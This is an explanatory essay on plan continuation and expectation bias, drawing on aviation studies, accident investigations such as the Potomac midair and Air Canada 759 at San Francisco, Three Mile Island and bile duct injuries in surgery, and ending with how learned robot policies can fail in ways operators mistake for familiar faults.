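A person is sometimes right to explain away two clues with the same excuse. If thick ice had built up, it would explain a second warm temperature reading as well as the first, so the second would add little evidence against the technician's interpretation. She has to ask whether she would expect the new clue if her existing excuse were true, or whether she needs another excuse. Needing a third unrelated excuse is evidence that her interpretation is wrong.

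The calculation assumes that she notices the clues. But a first idea also steers attention, as it did for the chess players whose eyes kept returning to the familiar mate, so people never notice some of the contrary evidence.

### Where the aviation finding comes from

Most research on plan continuation concerns pilots, and much of it goes back to *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents. The board had conducted major investigations of 75 of the 293 airline accidents between 1978 and 1990, and had named the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor in 37 of those 75. It then reviewed the records of these 37 accidents and identified 302 separate errors.

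The largest groups were 73 errors of procedure, 70 failures to monitor or challenge a colleague's error, and 51 "tactical decision errors". The tactical decision errors occurred in 25 of the accidents, and captains made 49 of them. In 26 cases, a captain who was flying the aircraft failed to act when the situation required a change, and 16 of those were failures to break off a landing and go around for another attempt. These 16 failures came from 10 accidents, because a crew could miss several chances to go around on the same approach.

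A second pilot often failed to stop the error. Failures to monitor or challenge occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. The error that most often went unchallenged was a captain's failure to make a needed decision. An omission may be harder to challenge than a wrong action because there is no single moment when the captain visibly does something wrong.

In *Errors in Aviation Decision Making*, Orasanu and Martin (1998) found that crews who made tactical decision errors had commonly continued with their original plan when conditions suggested another. A second paper with the same main title, by Martin, Davison and colleagues (1998), put the share at about three quarters, which would be roughly 38 of the 51 errors. The share is high partly because the NTSB's definition of a tactical decision error included failing to change course after a signal to do so.

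Orasanu and Martin suggested four contributing factors. The cues may be ambiguous, especially when conditions worsen gradually and a crew does not update its assessment quickly enough. Crews may underestimate the risk. Their goals may conflict, as when an airline wants both safety and punctuality. They may also fail to think through what will happen if they continue. These are hypotheses drawn from accident reports. Fatigue may also contribute. In the NTSB review, crew members who had been awake longer than the typical 11 or 12 hours made more tactical decision errors than the others.

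The accident counts cannot show how dangerous it is to continue. Orasanu and Martin say in a note that nobody knows how often pilots continued in very similar conditions and landed safely. Suppose crews meet doubtful weather on 10,000 approaches, continue on 9,000 and divert on 1,000, and one flight in 1,000 has an accident either way. Nine of the ten accidents would then follow a decision to continue, even though continuing was no more dangerous than diverting.

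Reports of incidents that ended without a crash help a little with this problem. Orasanu, Fischer and Davison (2002), in *Risk Perception*, cite an analysis that found plan continuation in 62% of bad-weather accidents among private and charter flights. The figure was 35% in pilots' voluntary reports of weather-related decisions on the same kinds of flight. We would expect this gap if continuing with a plan makes an accident more likely. But analysts may be more likely to call a decision an error when they know the flight crashed, and pilots choose which incidents to report.

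### Misjudged conditions or accepted risk?

Cockpit recordings sometimes show that a crew had noticed the contrary evidence. In March 2000 a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737 came in to land at Burbank, California, much too fast. The captain called for the last setting of the flaps (the panels that extend from the wing for landing) and added, "it won't go, I know that". Rosser (2025), in *Plan Continuation Error and the Five Hazardous Attitudes*, takes this to mean that the captain knew the aircraft was above the speed limit for that setting. The aircraft touched down at 180 knots instead of the planned 138 and ran off the end of the runway.

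American Airlines Flight 1420 crashed on landing at Little Rock, Arkansas, in June 1999, killing the captain and ten passengers. According to Rosser, its crew also knew that a limit had been exceeded, in this case the maximum crosswind for a wet runway, and continued the approach. They had left Dallas more than two hours late and believed they could land before the thunderstorms arrived. According to a NASA presentation (2009), they received a series of wind reports that varied but grew worse. They discussed whether the landing was still legal, but not whether to continue the approach.

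Rosser attributes the Little Rock decision to a feeling of invulnerability. The recording can show that the pilots knew the limit, but it can hardly show that they felt invulnerable. People can knowingly break a limit because they accept the danger, or because they think the limit leaves a wide margin and the danger is small. In the second case, they have misjudged the conditions even though they read every instrument correctly.

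To separate the two explanations, Orasanu and colleagues had airline pilots think aloud as they worked through two written scenarios that unfolded in steps. In the first, a flight already four hours late was waiting to take off with a storm nearby and a chance of windshear, a sudden change in wind that can reduce an aircraft's lift; 64% of the pilots chose to take off. In the second, bad weather was delaying an approach on Christmas Eve, with fuel running down and the airport about to close for the night; 66% chose to divert.

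The pilots had reports of other aircraft losing differing amounts of airspeed in the wind. Those who took off saw the latest, smaller loss as a sign that the weather was improving, while those who waited saw the variation as a sign that the wind was unstable. The pilots who took off also stressed that the storm was behind them and still eight miles away, but those who waited stressed that it was getting closer. In both scenarios, favourable judgements of conditions made up about 12.5% of what the pilots who continued said, compared with 6% for the others.

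This is better evidence that pilots misjudged the conditions than that they knowingly accepted the risk, though neither scenario had a single correct answer, so they may only have differed in judgement. Of those who continued, 90% also added precautions, such as taking off at full power. The results also give no sign of a stable taste for risk. Only 41% of pilots were cautious in both scenarios or bold in both, and about 46% would have been consistent by chance if each pilot's two choices had been unrelated.

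However, people who have decided to continue may describe the weather favourably to justify the decision. At the first step of the approach scenario, before conditions became bad, 68% of the pilots who eventually diverted were already considering it, compared with 30% of those who continued. One pilot who continued in the take-off scenario said, "Nothing has come up that would make me decide not to make the departure," and others may have reasoned the same way. A pilot who asks whether each new report is enough by itself to stop the flight can accept a long series of worsening reports, much as the technician explained away her three clues.

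In *Visual Flight Rules (VFR) Flight into Adverse Weather* (2000), Wiegmann and Goh put 32 pilots from a university training programme in a flight simulator to measure directly how they judged the weather. None was qualified to fly by instruments alone, so they had to stay in weather where they could see their way. After about 45 minutes, visibility fell from five miles to two, below the legal minimum, and the pilots had five minutes to turn back or divert. Twenty-two of the 32 flew on.

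When the screen went blank, the pilots who had continued overestimated the visibility by an average of 1.4 miles, while those who had diverted had an average error of zero. The usual legal minimum is three miles, so their average estimate of 3.4 miles suggests that many who continued thought they were still within the rules. They also rated their skill slightly higher, at 4.6 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.3. Both groups overestimated the height of the cloud base by more than 2,000 feet.

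Wiegmann and Goh could tell with 87% accuracy which pilots had continued, using the pilots' visibility estimates, self-rated skill and how often they said they took risks. That is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing "continued" for everyone would have been right 69% of the time, and the researchers had chosen these measures using the same pilots. The pilots also gave their estimates after deciding, so the decision could have affected what they remembered.

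Ahlstrom, Caddigan and colleagues (2019), in *General Aviation Pilot Situation Assessment and Decision-Making During Flights*, ran two simulations, one with 93 private pilots and one with 95, and found that pilots on average underestimated visibility. A general tendency to overestimate visibility therefore cannot explain why pilots fly on into bad weather, though a minority may overestimate it and continue for that reason.

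### The distance already flown

If pilots accept more risk as they invest more in a flight, which economists call the sunk-cost effect, they should be more willing to continue when the weather turns bad near the destination than when it turns bad earlier. Two simulator experiments tested this prediction and found opposite results.

Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare (2002), in *The Role of Situation Assessment and Flight Experience in Pilots' Decisions*, had pilots meet bad weather either early or late in a cross-country flight. Those who met it early flew further into it before diverting and gave more optimistic estimates of conditions. This is the reverse of a sunk-cost effect. These pilots may still have been relying on the good weather they had set out in, while those who met bad weather later had more time to update their assessment.

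*Effects of distance flown on pilot decision making in continued flight*, a paper in the *Journal of Safety Research*, describes a 2024 experiment in which 36 licensed pilots each flew two simulated flights, one along a coast under lowering cloud and one over a mountain range as cloud spread beneath the aircraft. The pilots broke the rules for visual flight in 42% of the flights. On the coastal flight, as expected, pilots who had already flown further were more likely to continue.

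The two experiments used different weather, and one measured how far pilots flew before diverting while the other measured whether they continued. Having flown farther may therefore make a pilot more likely to divert, because there has been more time to notice that the weather has changed, or less likely, because there is more reason to want to arrive. On a coastal flight under low cloud, the danger is fairly plain, so motivation can play a larger part in the decision to continue.

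Motivation can also influence pilots without their noticing. Baron (2011), in *Pilot Weather Decision Making and the Influence of Passenger Pressure*, had passengers urge pilots in a simulator either to continue or to divert. Pilots flew further into bad weather when the passenger urged them to continue and less far when the passenger urged them to divert, but they were largely unaware of the influence. The term "accepted risk" can suggest a deliberate choice, which these pilots do not seem to have made.

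### Are experienced pilots more likely to carry on?

Most of these studies also recorded the pilots' experience. In *Cue-utilisation typologies and pilots' pre-flight and in-flight weather decision-making*, Wiggins, Azar and colleagues (2014) measured a skill that usually comes with experience. They tested how well 57 pilots picked up and used flying-related cues, then chose 20 with stronger or weaker scores to fly a simulator into slowly worsening weather.

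| Study | Pilots | Who carried on, or went further? |
|---|---|---|
| Wiegmann and Goh | 32 trainees and recent trainees | No difference in experience |
| Orasanu and colleagues | Airline captains and first officers | No difference between ranks |
| Wiegmann and colleagues | Pilots on a cross-country flight | Less experienced pilots |
| Baron | Private, commercial and airline-qualified pilots | Private pilots qualified to fly by instruments |
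| Distance-flown experiment | 36 licensed pilots | More active and better-qualified pilots |
| Wiggins and colleagues | 20 pilots chosen by cue use | Pilots who used cues better |

The studies disagree partly because they tested different people. Wiegmann and Goh's pilots had between 30 and 259 hours of flying, so the finding of no difference is not evidence about veterans. In Baron's study, as in the chess studies, the middle group did worst. Private pilots with an instrument qualification went further than both the low-time pilots without one and the high-time professionals. They may have known enough to feel safe in cloud but not enough to judge when they weren't. But unlike the low-time pilots, they could fly on instruments if they lost sight of the ground, so going further was less reckless for them.

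In the distance-flown experiment, the pilots who continued were better qualified, flew more often, perceived the risks differently and tolerated more risk. This is the most direct evidence here that qualified pilots are more likely to continue, but it suggests that they do so at least partly because they accept more risk. Bold pilots may also fly more and earn more qualifications, in which case boldness would explain both their greater experience and their decision to continue.

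The result from Wiggins and colleagues is harder to interpret. The pilots who used cues better mostly continued as planned, while the others tended to descend or divert. Perhaps the skilled pilots trusted their first reading too much, or perhaps they read the weather correctly and saw that they could continue for longer. Whether continuing was an error depends on what the weather would have done next. Few of these experiments had the kind of agreed right answer that a chess position has.

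Incident reports don't settle the question either. *Weather-Related Decision Errors* (2000) describes an analysis of 276 reports of flights that met bad weather. Pilots' hours of experience were related to whether they continued the flight, but so were poor visibility and conflict within the crew, and the relevant factors differed between private, charter and airline flights. Airline pilots usually have more hours, better equipment and a second pilot, so we can learn little about the effect of experience from hours alone.

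Long experience could make pilots more willing to continue because it gives them a misleading record. Suppose that flying on in a certain kind of weather ends in an accident once in 1,000 flights. A pilot who has done it 100 times has about a 90% chance of never having had an accident. Orasanu and Martin argue that crews who have succeeded in similar conditions expect to succeed again, which they connect with Reason's frequency gambling. An experiment reported in The Psychologist, a British magazine, suggests why such a record would persuade pilots. Pilots rated other pilots' decisions to fly more harshly when the flight had ended in a crash, even though the information available beforehand was the same. Pilots who judge their own decisions this way will consider a decision good even when they landed safely by luck.

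Some evidence from real accidents points the other way. In *Pilot Decision Making in Weather-Related Night Fatal Helicopter Emergency Medical Service Accidents*, Aherne, Zhang and colleagues (2018) studied fatal accidents of American air-ambulance helicopters. Most of those on visual flights at night involved bad weather. Pilots with less than six years in air-ambulance work were more likely to have a night accident. Such evidence matters because nearly all the research on experience and weather used simulators, where nobody can be hurt (Udo-Imeh, *Dimensions of Pilot Experience and their Contribution to Adverse Weather Decision Making*).

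Inexperience was the most common cause of the poor decisions that Klein reviewed, which also suggests that it is the greater danger. Orasanu and Martin list his other two causes as lack of information and a failure to imagine properly how an action would turn out. They add that an inexperienced person may lack the knowledge to understand the situation correctly, or may not know what else they could do. A pilot who has never diverted may carry on for the second reason, even after recognising that the weather has changed.

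## What do accident investigations show?

Accident investigators study mistakes that did harm or nearly did, whereas most of the evidence so far comes from chess positions, written cases and simulators. Investigators often conclude that a trained person saw or heard what they expected rather than what was there, which they call expectation bias. In the NTSB's definition, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, someone who expects one situation is "less likely to notice cues" that it is really another. Beginners can have expectations too, so a finding of expectation bias does not by itself show that experience caused the error.

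### One airliner among five

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter was following a published route south along the river while an instructor evaluated another pilot's flying with night vision goggles. The jet was approaching runway 1 straight from the south when the controller asked its crew to land on runway 33 instead, so it swung east and came back across the helicopter's route from the left.

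From the helicopter, the jet looked like ordinary traffic for runway 1. Five airliners were approaching from the south, about 3 to 20 miles away, each visible as a point of light. Homendy, the board's chairwoman, testified in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that only 5–7% of northbound arrivals had used runway 33 in the previous year. Some of the helicopter unit's pilots had never encountered a runway 33 arrival on that route. When the controller pointed out the jet, the helicopter's instructor replied almost at once that he had it in sight. He asked for visual separation, in which a pilot who can see another aircraft takes responsibility for avoiding it.

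The crew missed several cues that could have distinguished the jet from other aircraft. The controller's first message placed the jet just south of a bridge over the river, but static removed the word "circling." About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller asked whether they had the jet in sight but gave no direction or distance. By then the jet was outside the goggles' narrow field of view for anyone looking straight ahead, and because it was on a collision course, it hardly moved against the city lights. Seventeen seconds before the collision, the controller told them to pass behind the jet, but one of the helicopter's pilots pressed a transmit button for 0.8 seconds and blocked most of the instruction. The crew also carried tablets that could display traffic, but *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Bramble, 2026) notes that pilots did not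 usually consult them at low level on these routes and probably could not have heard their alerts.

The crew did hear one important cue, "runway 33". An airliner landing there has to cross the helicopter route, so once they knew the runway, it no longer mattered how rarely airliners used it. But the instructor had to work out the jet's path from the runway number while correcting the other pilot's altitude and use of the pedals and watching for cranes. Other pilots in the unit told investigators that they were not very familiar with approaches to that runway.

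Six seconds before the collision, the instructor told the other pilot to come left and added, "I think that's why he's asking." Moving left would have taken them further from traffic for runway 1, but it took them towards the jet. This is the best evidence that the instructor had the wrong aircraft in mind. The NTSB concluded that he had probably picked out the wrong one, and that he had not positively identified the jet when he first replied. It thought this first reply was probably automatic. Only picking out the wrong aircraft is misrecognition, while automatically requesting the arrangement that always got helicopters through quickly is closer to a habit. He may have begun with the habit and settled on a wrong aircraft later.

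The NTSB's probable cause, set out in NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), covers much more than the crew. In the board's order:

- The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, did not regularly review its routes and the available data, and did not act on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision.
- The air traffic system relied too heavily on visual separation to keep traffic moving, without considering the limits of what pilots can see and avoid.
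- The helicopter crew did not apply visual separation effectively.
- The tower team lost track of the situation under a high workload, after combining the helicopter and airliner positions and without a process for assessing risk. They put tasks in the wrong order, gave inadequate traffic advice and issued no safety alerts to either crew.
- The Army did not make sure that its pilots knew how far their altimeters could be wrong, so the crew flew above the route's maximum altitude.

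The board listed five contributing factors: the limits of the collision warnings on both aircraft; an arrival rate and airline schedules that strained the tower; the Army's unfinished safety management system; the FAA's failure to carry out earlier NTSB recommendations and follow its own safety system; and poor data sharing between the organisations involved.

Misidentifying an airliner at night is usually survivable if the routes keep the two aircraft apart. Most of the Army pilots whom investigators interviewed wrongly believed that this route separated them from airliners as long as they stayed at or below its published altitudes. The NTSB thinks the controller did not expect a conflict because pilots who said they had traffic in sight had repeatedly kept clear of it.

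The crew were qualified but not veterans. The instructor had 968 flying hours and the other pilot 454.

### A taxiway taken for a runway

The pilots in San Francisco had far more experience. Shortly before midnight on 7 July 2017, an Air Canada Airbus with 140 people aboard was approaching runway 28R, the right-hand of two parallel runways. The left-hand runway, 28L, had closed for the night and its runway lights were off. To the right of 28R was taxiway C, where four airliners were waiting to take off.

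The pilots expected to see two runways and mistook runway 28R for 28L and the taxiway for 28R, so they aimed for the taxiway. The captain had 20,000 flying hours and had landed there "lots of times", always with both runways lit. The first officer had 10,000 hours and had landed on 28R two nights earlier, 18 minutes before 28L closed. This fits what Reason called the first exception, which is the first time someone meets a case where a usually reliable rule doesn't apply.

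According to Flight Safety Australia's *Minutes to midnight*, the notice of the closure was a few coded letters on page 8 of a 27-page package. A message about conditions at the airport also mentioned it, but the pilots did not recall seeing that part. The airport's instrument landing system, a radio signal that shows whether an aircraft is lined up with the runway, would have revealed the error. But pilots had to enter its frequency by hand, which no other approach in the airline's A320 database required. The first officer did not enter it, and the captain did not check.

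At 300 feet, the captain saw lights across what he thought was the runway, so the first officer asked whether they were cleared to land. The controller answered that nobody else was on runway 28R. This was true, but the pilots were not lined up with 28R, so the answer reinforced their mistake. The first officer was poorly placed to catch the captain's error because he had been looking down at the controls, and when he looked up, he assumed the captain had lined up with the right runway.

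The pilots broke off the landing after passing over the first waiting airliner, and the Airbus sank to about 60 feet over the second. It came within about 10 to 20 feet of the aircraft below, according to *NTSB Report on Air Canada 759 Taxiway Incident at SFO* (Trescott, 2018), a transcription of the board's public meeting. The pilots said afterwards that they had not seen any aircraft on the taxiway. They thought they had started to climb away at 400 feet, but the flight data showed that they had started at 89 feet.

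The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew mistaking the taxiway for the runway. It found that they made this mistake because they had not reviewed the notices effectively and so did not know the other runway had closed. The contributing factors were expectation bias, the failure to tune the landing system, fatigue, poor teamwork in the cockpit, and the way the airline presented the approach procedure and the notices. The captain had been awake for more than 19 hours, and it was nearly 3 a.m. in Toronto, where the flight had begun. The NTSB thought fatigue had probably contributed both to the first misreading and to the delay in correcting it, so the incident can't show how expectation alone would have affected a rested crew.

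The board found that the cues showing the aircraft was lined up with the taxiway were not enough to overcome the pilots' belief, and that more obvious cues near the airport's seawall had probably prompted the captain to climb. So the pilots could still respond to contrary evidence, but their expectation meant they needed a great deal of it, like a person in the diffusion model who starts close to the wrong answer.

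### A reactor that looked full

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water began to escape from the reactor. The operators were watching the water level in the pressurizer, a tank of water and steam that keeps the reactor's water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *an extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979) explains that operators learned to use this level to judge whether the reactor had enough water.

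That morning the water level rose even though water was escaping, partly because the remaining water was heating up and expanding, so the plant looked like one with too much water. Pressure was the cue that distinguished the leak from an overfilled plant. Two minutes into the accident, it fell sharply while the level kept rising, as TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island* describes, and emergency pumps automatically began adding 1,000 gallons a minute.

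The operators feared that the pressurizer would fill completely, leaving no steam to cushion changes in pressure, so they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that the reactor core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not reduced the flow.

This case is a less certain example of expert misrecognition than the two from aviation. The Air Canada pilots would have understood their mistake as soon as someone reminded them that 28L was closed. The operators here could see the pressure falling, but may not have known what that meant when the level was rising. According to the President's Commission, the nuclear regulator had concentrated on accidents in which a large pipe breaks. *A Little Background*, a blog post by Devanney, describes an earlier stuck valve at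 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators also followed their training and stopped the emergency pumps. If two crews with similar training made the same error, the training is a more likely explanation than the habits of one crew. As at Oyster Creek, the operators relied on a level that usually matched the one they cared about, but here they had learned to do so in training as well as on the job.

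### The wrong duct on the screen

Surgery offers many more cases of a single error. The gallbladder stores bile, and the short cystic duct connects it to the common bile duct, the main duct from the liver to the intestine. To remove the gallbladder, a surgeon cuts the cystic duct and must leave the common bile duct intact. In laparoscopic surgery, the surgeon works through small incisions with long instruments and watches a camera image on a screen. Surgeons injure the bile ducts in about one in 1,000 laparoscopic gallbladder removals.

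In *Causes and Prevention of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries* (2003), Way, Stewart and colleagues examined 252 of these injuries in patients whom other doctors had referred to them. They had the surgeons' notes, X-rays and records of repair operations, as well as unedited videotapes of the original operation for 22 cases.

In the most common type of injury (61% of the series), the surgeon deliberately cut the main duct, believing it was the cystic duct. The neck of the gallbladder had stuck to the main duct and hidden the cystic duct. When the surgeon pulled on the gallbladder, the main duct came into view and seemed to run straight into the gallbladder's base, as the cystic duct normally does.

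As the surgeon cleared the tissue around the main duct, the duct became free to move with the gallbladder and looked more and more like the cystic duct. In six of the videotaped operations, the surgeon was also pulling the gallbladder towards the patient's head rather than sideways, which lined up the two ducts.

The 13 tapes of this type of injury contained signs that the duct was the main one. In all of them, the duct could be followed behind the first part of the intestine, where the main duct goes. The metal clips were too short to close it completely. In eight operations the upper part of the main duct was visible during the dissection, but only four of the surgeons noticed it. Way and colleagues found no difference between the tapes that would explain why. When surgeons did see an unexpected duct after the cut, they usually took it for an "accessory" duct, a harmless extra duct that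 some people have.

Way and colleagues attributed 97% of the injuries to misperception and 3% to poor skill. In 188 operations, or 75%, the surgeon finished without suspecting an injury. Surgeons recognised the other 64 injuries during the operation, but only 15 early enough to limit the damage.

The 97% depends on how the researchers sorted the errors. They counted an error as misperception when a surgeon cut one duct believing it was another, or damaged an unseen duct while working at what seemed a safe distance. They counted it as an error of knowledge or judgement only when the surgeon had departed from the standard method or operated on an unsuitable patient. A surgeon who followed every step but had never learned what a hidden cystic duct looks like would therefore count as misperceiving. Based on the figures for each type, surgeons mistook one duct for another in about 72% of the injuries,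 which is the better estimate of how many involved something like misrecognition. In *Laparoscopic bile duct injury*, Dekker and Hugh (2008) found such a mistake in 42 of 49 other patients, or 86%.

### Reading an X-ray with and without suspicion

Surgeons can check which duct they have found by injecting dye into it through a tube and taking an X-ray. In the series by Way and colleagues, 43 of the 60 routine X-rays showed the injury, but the surgeons read only nine of them correctly. In 28 of the 34 they misread, the ducts nearer the liver were missing from the image or the main duct was pinched where the tube entered, and the surgeon overlooked what this meant. In the other six, the tube was in the duct from the right side of the liver. When surgeons took an X-ray because they suspected an injury, they detected it in 17 of 18 cases.

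The table compares these results with other opportunities to notice the injury in the same series. Some cases appear in more than one row.

| What the surgeon had | Cases | Recognised the injury |
|---|---|---|
| An unusual finding that did not involve a duct | 36 | 0 |
| Open surgery after trouble seeing the area | 33 | 6 |
| A routine X-ray that showed the injury | 43 | 9 |
| An extra duct or leaking bile | 88 | 55 |
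| An X-ray taken on suspicion | 18 | 17 |

The X-ray results suggest that expectation affected how surgeons read the image, but the two groups of X-rays are not a fair comparison. A surgeon who suspects an injury has already seen something wrong, such as leaking bile, and the injury may be easier to see on the X-ray. A series of injured patients also understates how well surgeons read routine X-rays, because it leaves out patients whose surgeons prevented an injury by reading the X-ray correctly before cutting.

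A surgeon also has some reason to doubt that a slightly odd routine X-ray shows an injury. Only one operation in 1,000 ends in an injury, so ducts missing from the image may well mean that the dye ran the other way. But another X-ray takes minutes and a severed main duct can require major repair surgery, so it makes sense to check even when an injury is unlikely.

In *Influence of Confirmation Bias on Intra-operative Identification of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries*, Stewart and Way later studied 280 injuries to see how much contrary evidence surgeons needed to recognise an injury during the operation. Surgeons recognised none of the injuries when their reports mentioned no abnormality, 16% when they mentioned one, 33% with two, 74% with three and 82% with four. Stewart and Way conclude that surgeons needed three abnormalities to overcome their first interpretation. These surgeons may have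 explained away one or two abnormalities, as the technician in the cold store did with three clues.

The numbers may partly reflect how surgeons write reports. They usually dictate them after the operation, and a surgeon who has discovered an injury has good reason to list everything that looked odd. Some abnormalities also misled surgeons further. Surgeons recognised 13% of injuries when they had noted an unusual blood vessel, compared with 46% when they had not. One explanation is that a surgeon working in the wrong place finds an unexpected artery and concludes that the patient has unusual anatomy.

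### Losing touch and depth

The most common type of injury was relatively rare when surgeons operated through a large opening, so Way and colleagues think something about camera-guided surgery encourages the illusion. The surgeon sees the ducts from a fixed position on a flat screen, without depth perception. The surgeon also loses active touch, the ability to feel an object's edges, hardness and movement by exploring it by hand. In open surgery, a surgeon can feel the shape of a gallbladder hidden under tissue.

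Way and colleagues believe that the loss of touch matters most. This is plausible, because touch would give surgeons evidence that does not depend on how the ducts look. But the new technique introduced all these changes at once, and the series includes no operations in which surgeons lost one sense and kept the others, so it cannot separate the changes' effects.

After converting 33 of the operations to open surgery, surgeons could use their hands and see in depth, yet they discovered only six of the injuries. Touch evidently did not correct most of the mistakes once surgeons had made them. It might still have prevented some, since in many of these operations the surgeon may have cut the duct before converting. The evidence is also limited to difficult operations, in which surgeons opened the abdomen because they could not see well.

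### What hindsight adds

Investigators know the outcome, so they know which cues mattered. Way and colleagues say that the clues on their tapes of operations that went wrong were subtle but visible in hindsight. Researchers could test how visible the clues were at the time by mixing these tapes with tapes of uneventful operations and asking surgeons who did not know the outcomes to name each duct.

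Explanations based on expectation bias can also be circular. An investigator can infer from a missed cue that the pilot expected something else, then use that expectation to explain why the pilot missed the cue. The explanation is stronger when separate evidence shows what the pilot expected. In Washington, the cockpit recording captured the instructor's remark about coming left, but he did not survive to explain it. The San Francisco pilots could explain what they had expected, but their cockpit recording had been overwritten.

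Interviews have their own weakness because, as Homendy notes, expectations also change memories, making people recall events as more typical than they were. The Air Canada captain said in his first interview that he had seen the notice about the closed runway. Several weeks later he added that he and the first officer had discussed it but given it little weight, because they expected to land before the closure. The first officer could not remember whether they had discussed it.

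### The cases nobody investigates

Accident files contain few cases in which someone recognised the danger in time. A helicopter pilot who correctly picks out an airliner landing on runway 33 has nothing to report. Homendy mentioned this gap in the records of close encounters around Washington in her testimony. Nobody knows how often crews on that route had to make the same identification and got it right.

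In surgery, even the injury rate does not show how often surgeons make a mistake when the ducts lie in a misleading arrangement. Suppose surgeons mistake the main duct for the cystic duct once in 1,000 operations, and only when the ducts lie in that arrangement. If one patient in 100 has the arrangement, surgeons make the mistake in one of every ten such patients; if one patient in 1,000 has it, they make the mistake every time. A series of injured patients would look the same in both cases.

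The San Francisco case includes a rare record of a crew correcting a similar misreading. A Delta Boeing 737 landed on the same runway four minutes before the Air Canada flight. Its first officer said the construction lights were so bright that the crew could not find runway 28L. At first he thought the plane might be lined up with 28L and that the taxiway on the right could be 28R. According to ABC7 News' *Air Canada issues new report on dramatic near miss at SFO last year*, the crew also said that the airliners on the taxiway had stopped with their taxi lights off, which made it look more like a runway.

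The Delta pilots, however, had lateral guidance on their displays throughout the final approach. It showed that they were lined up with 28R, and they landed there. So two airline crews found the same lights misleading within four minutes, but only the Delta crew had set up the instrument that could show which runway was which. This is one pair of flights, and the Air Canada crew may also have been more tired. Still, it suggests that the outcome depended less on whether a crew formed a wrong first idea than on whether they had a discriminating cue that did not rely on how the lights looked. (Surgeons have likewise adopted checks on the ducts before cutting.)

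### Experience in the accident record

None of these investigations compared experts with novices facing the same situation. Airlines do not assign beginners to flights like the one landing at San Francisco at midnight, so airline accident reports nearly always describe experienced people. The same problem affects newer cases, such as the incident involving a Waymo robotaxi and a school bus.

Gallbladder surgery allows a rough comparison by experience. When fully trained surgeons were learning the camera-guided technique around 1990, they caused more injuries in their first dozen operations than in later ones. This is evidence against the idea that practice with a procedure makes this injury more likely. Way and colleagues add that the higher risk in early operations matters much less now, because trainees learn the operation under supervision.

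Dekker and Hugh point out that even experienced surgeons cause this injury too often. This can be true even if the risk is highest early in a surgeon's career. Suppose a surgeon injures a duct once in 200 operations during the first dozen and once in 1,000 after that. Over a career of 1,000 operations, we would expect 0.06 injuries in the first dozen and 0.99 in the rest. Surgeons past the learning stage would then cause about 94% of the injuries, even though their risk per operation was one-fifth as high.

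Many of the surgeons on that early learning curve had removed gallbladders through open surgery for years and knew the anatomy well, but had never had to recognise it on a screen. Their experience may have protected them from worse mistakes, or it may have given them a mental picture of the ducts that was misleading when they worked from a camera image. The higher injury rate is compatible with either explanation, because it includes every kind of injury and there were no complete beginners to compare them with.

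## How can a learned robot policy's failure look like something familiar?

Remote operators supervise robots and advise them, correct them or take control. A learned policy is a robot controller trained from data to turn camera images and instructions into movements without hand-written rules. When one replaces a conventional program, operators may face a change like the surgeons' move to camera-guided operations. The policy's failures can look like the slips and delays that operators already know but have different causes.

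### From pictures to movements

One widely studied policy is π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence. Abbas and Seraj (2026), in *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, describe a version that works roughly as follows:

1. Two cameras each supply a small picture, 224 by 224 pixels. The policy also receives the instruction and the current positions of the joints and gripper.
2. A network trained on pictures and text combines these inputs, so the words of the instruction affect how it represents each part of the pictures.
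3. A second network starts from random numbers and adjusts them in stages until they form the next 15 movements, about one second's worth. Each has a command for seven joints and a value that opens or closes the gripper.
4. The arm carries out some or all of these movements, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle starts again.

The policy's output always consists of movements. If the object named in the instruction is missing, step 3 still produces 15 movements, because no part of the output stands for "object not found". Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) note in *EQC* that such policies usually give little indication of whether their behaviour is still reliable, and propose a way to add a warning signal.

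A conventional robot controller has limits that engineers set in advance. If a motor draws too much current or someone opens a safety gate, the controller stops the arm and displays a fault code, which narrows down the possible causes. Some failures produce no code, such as when the gripper closes on an empty tray that has no sensor. A learned policy usually sends its movements to a controller of this kind, which checks whether the arm follows the commands but not whether the commands make sense. The robot can therefore pack the wrong item without triggering a fault code.

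A fault in that lower layer can also make a sound policy look bad. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) describes tests of another policy, OpenVLA-OFT, on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. When the researchers corrupted only the policy's position readings, it still succeeded in 97% of attempts, probably because it could find the arm in the pictures. But errors of 2 cm in the controller's readings moved the arm to the wrong places and cut success from 96% to 47%.

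### One pause, three causes

Suppose a robot arm packs orders in the frozen-food warehouse while a remote operator watches through a camera. The instruction is "put the peas then the corn in the box". The gripper moves over the bag of peas and stops.

| Cause | What has happened | Discriminating cue | Useful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow network | The policy runs on a distant computer, and its commands arrive late. | The connection shows a long delay, and the arm moves in bursts. | Wait, or restore the connection. |
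| Unfamiliar camera view | Someone has knocked the camera, so the peas appear in an unusual part of the picture. | Today's picture doesn't line up with yesterday's, and the arm has trouble with other objects too. | Straighten the camera, or guide the arm by hand. |
| Misread instruction | The policy links "in the box" only to the corn. | Other tasks go normally, and a clearer wording changes what the arm does. | Reword the instruction. |

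The wrong response may seem to work. If the operator rewords the instruction while the network is slow, the delayed commands may arrive a moment later, and the arm will start moving as though the new wording had helped.

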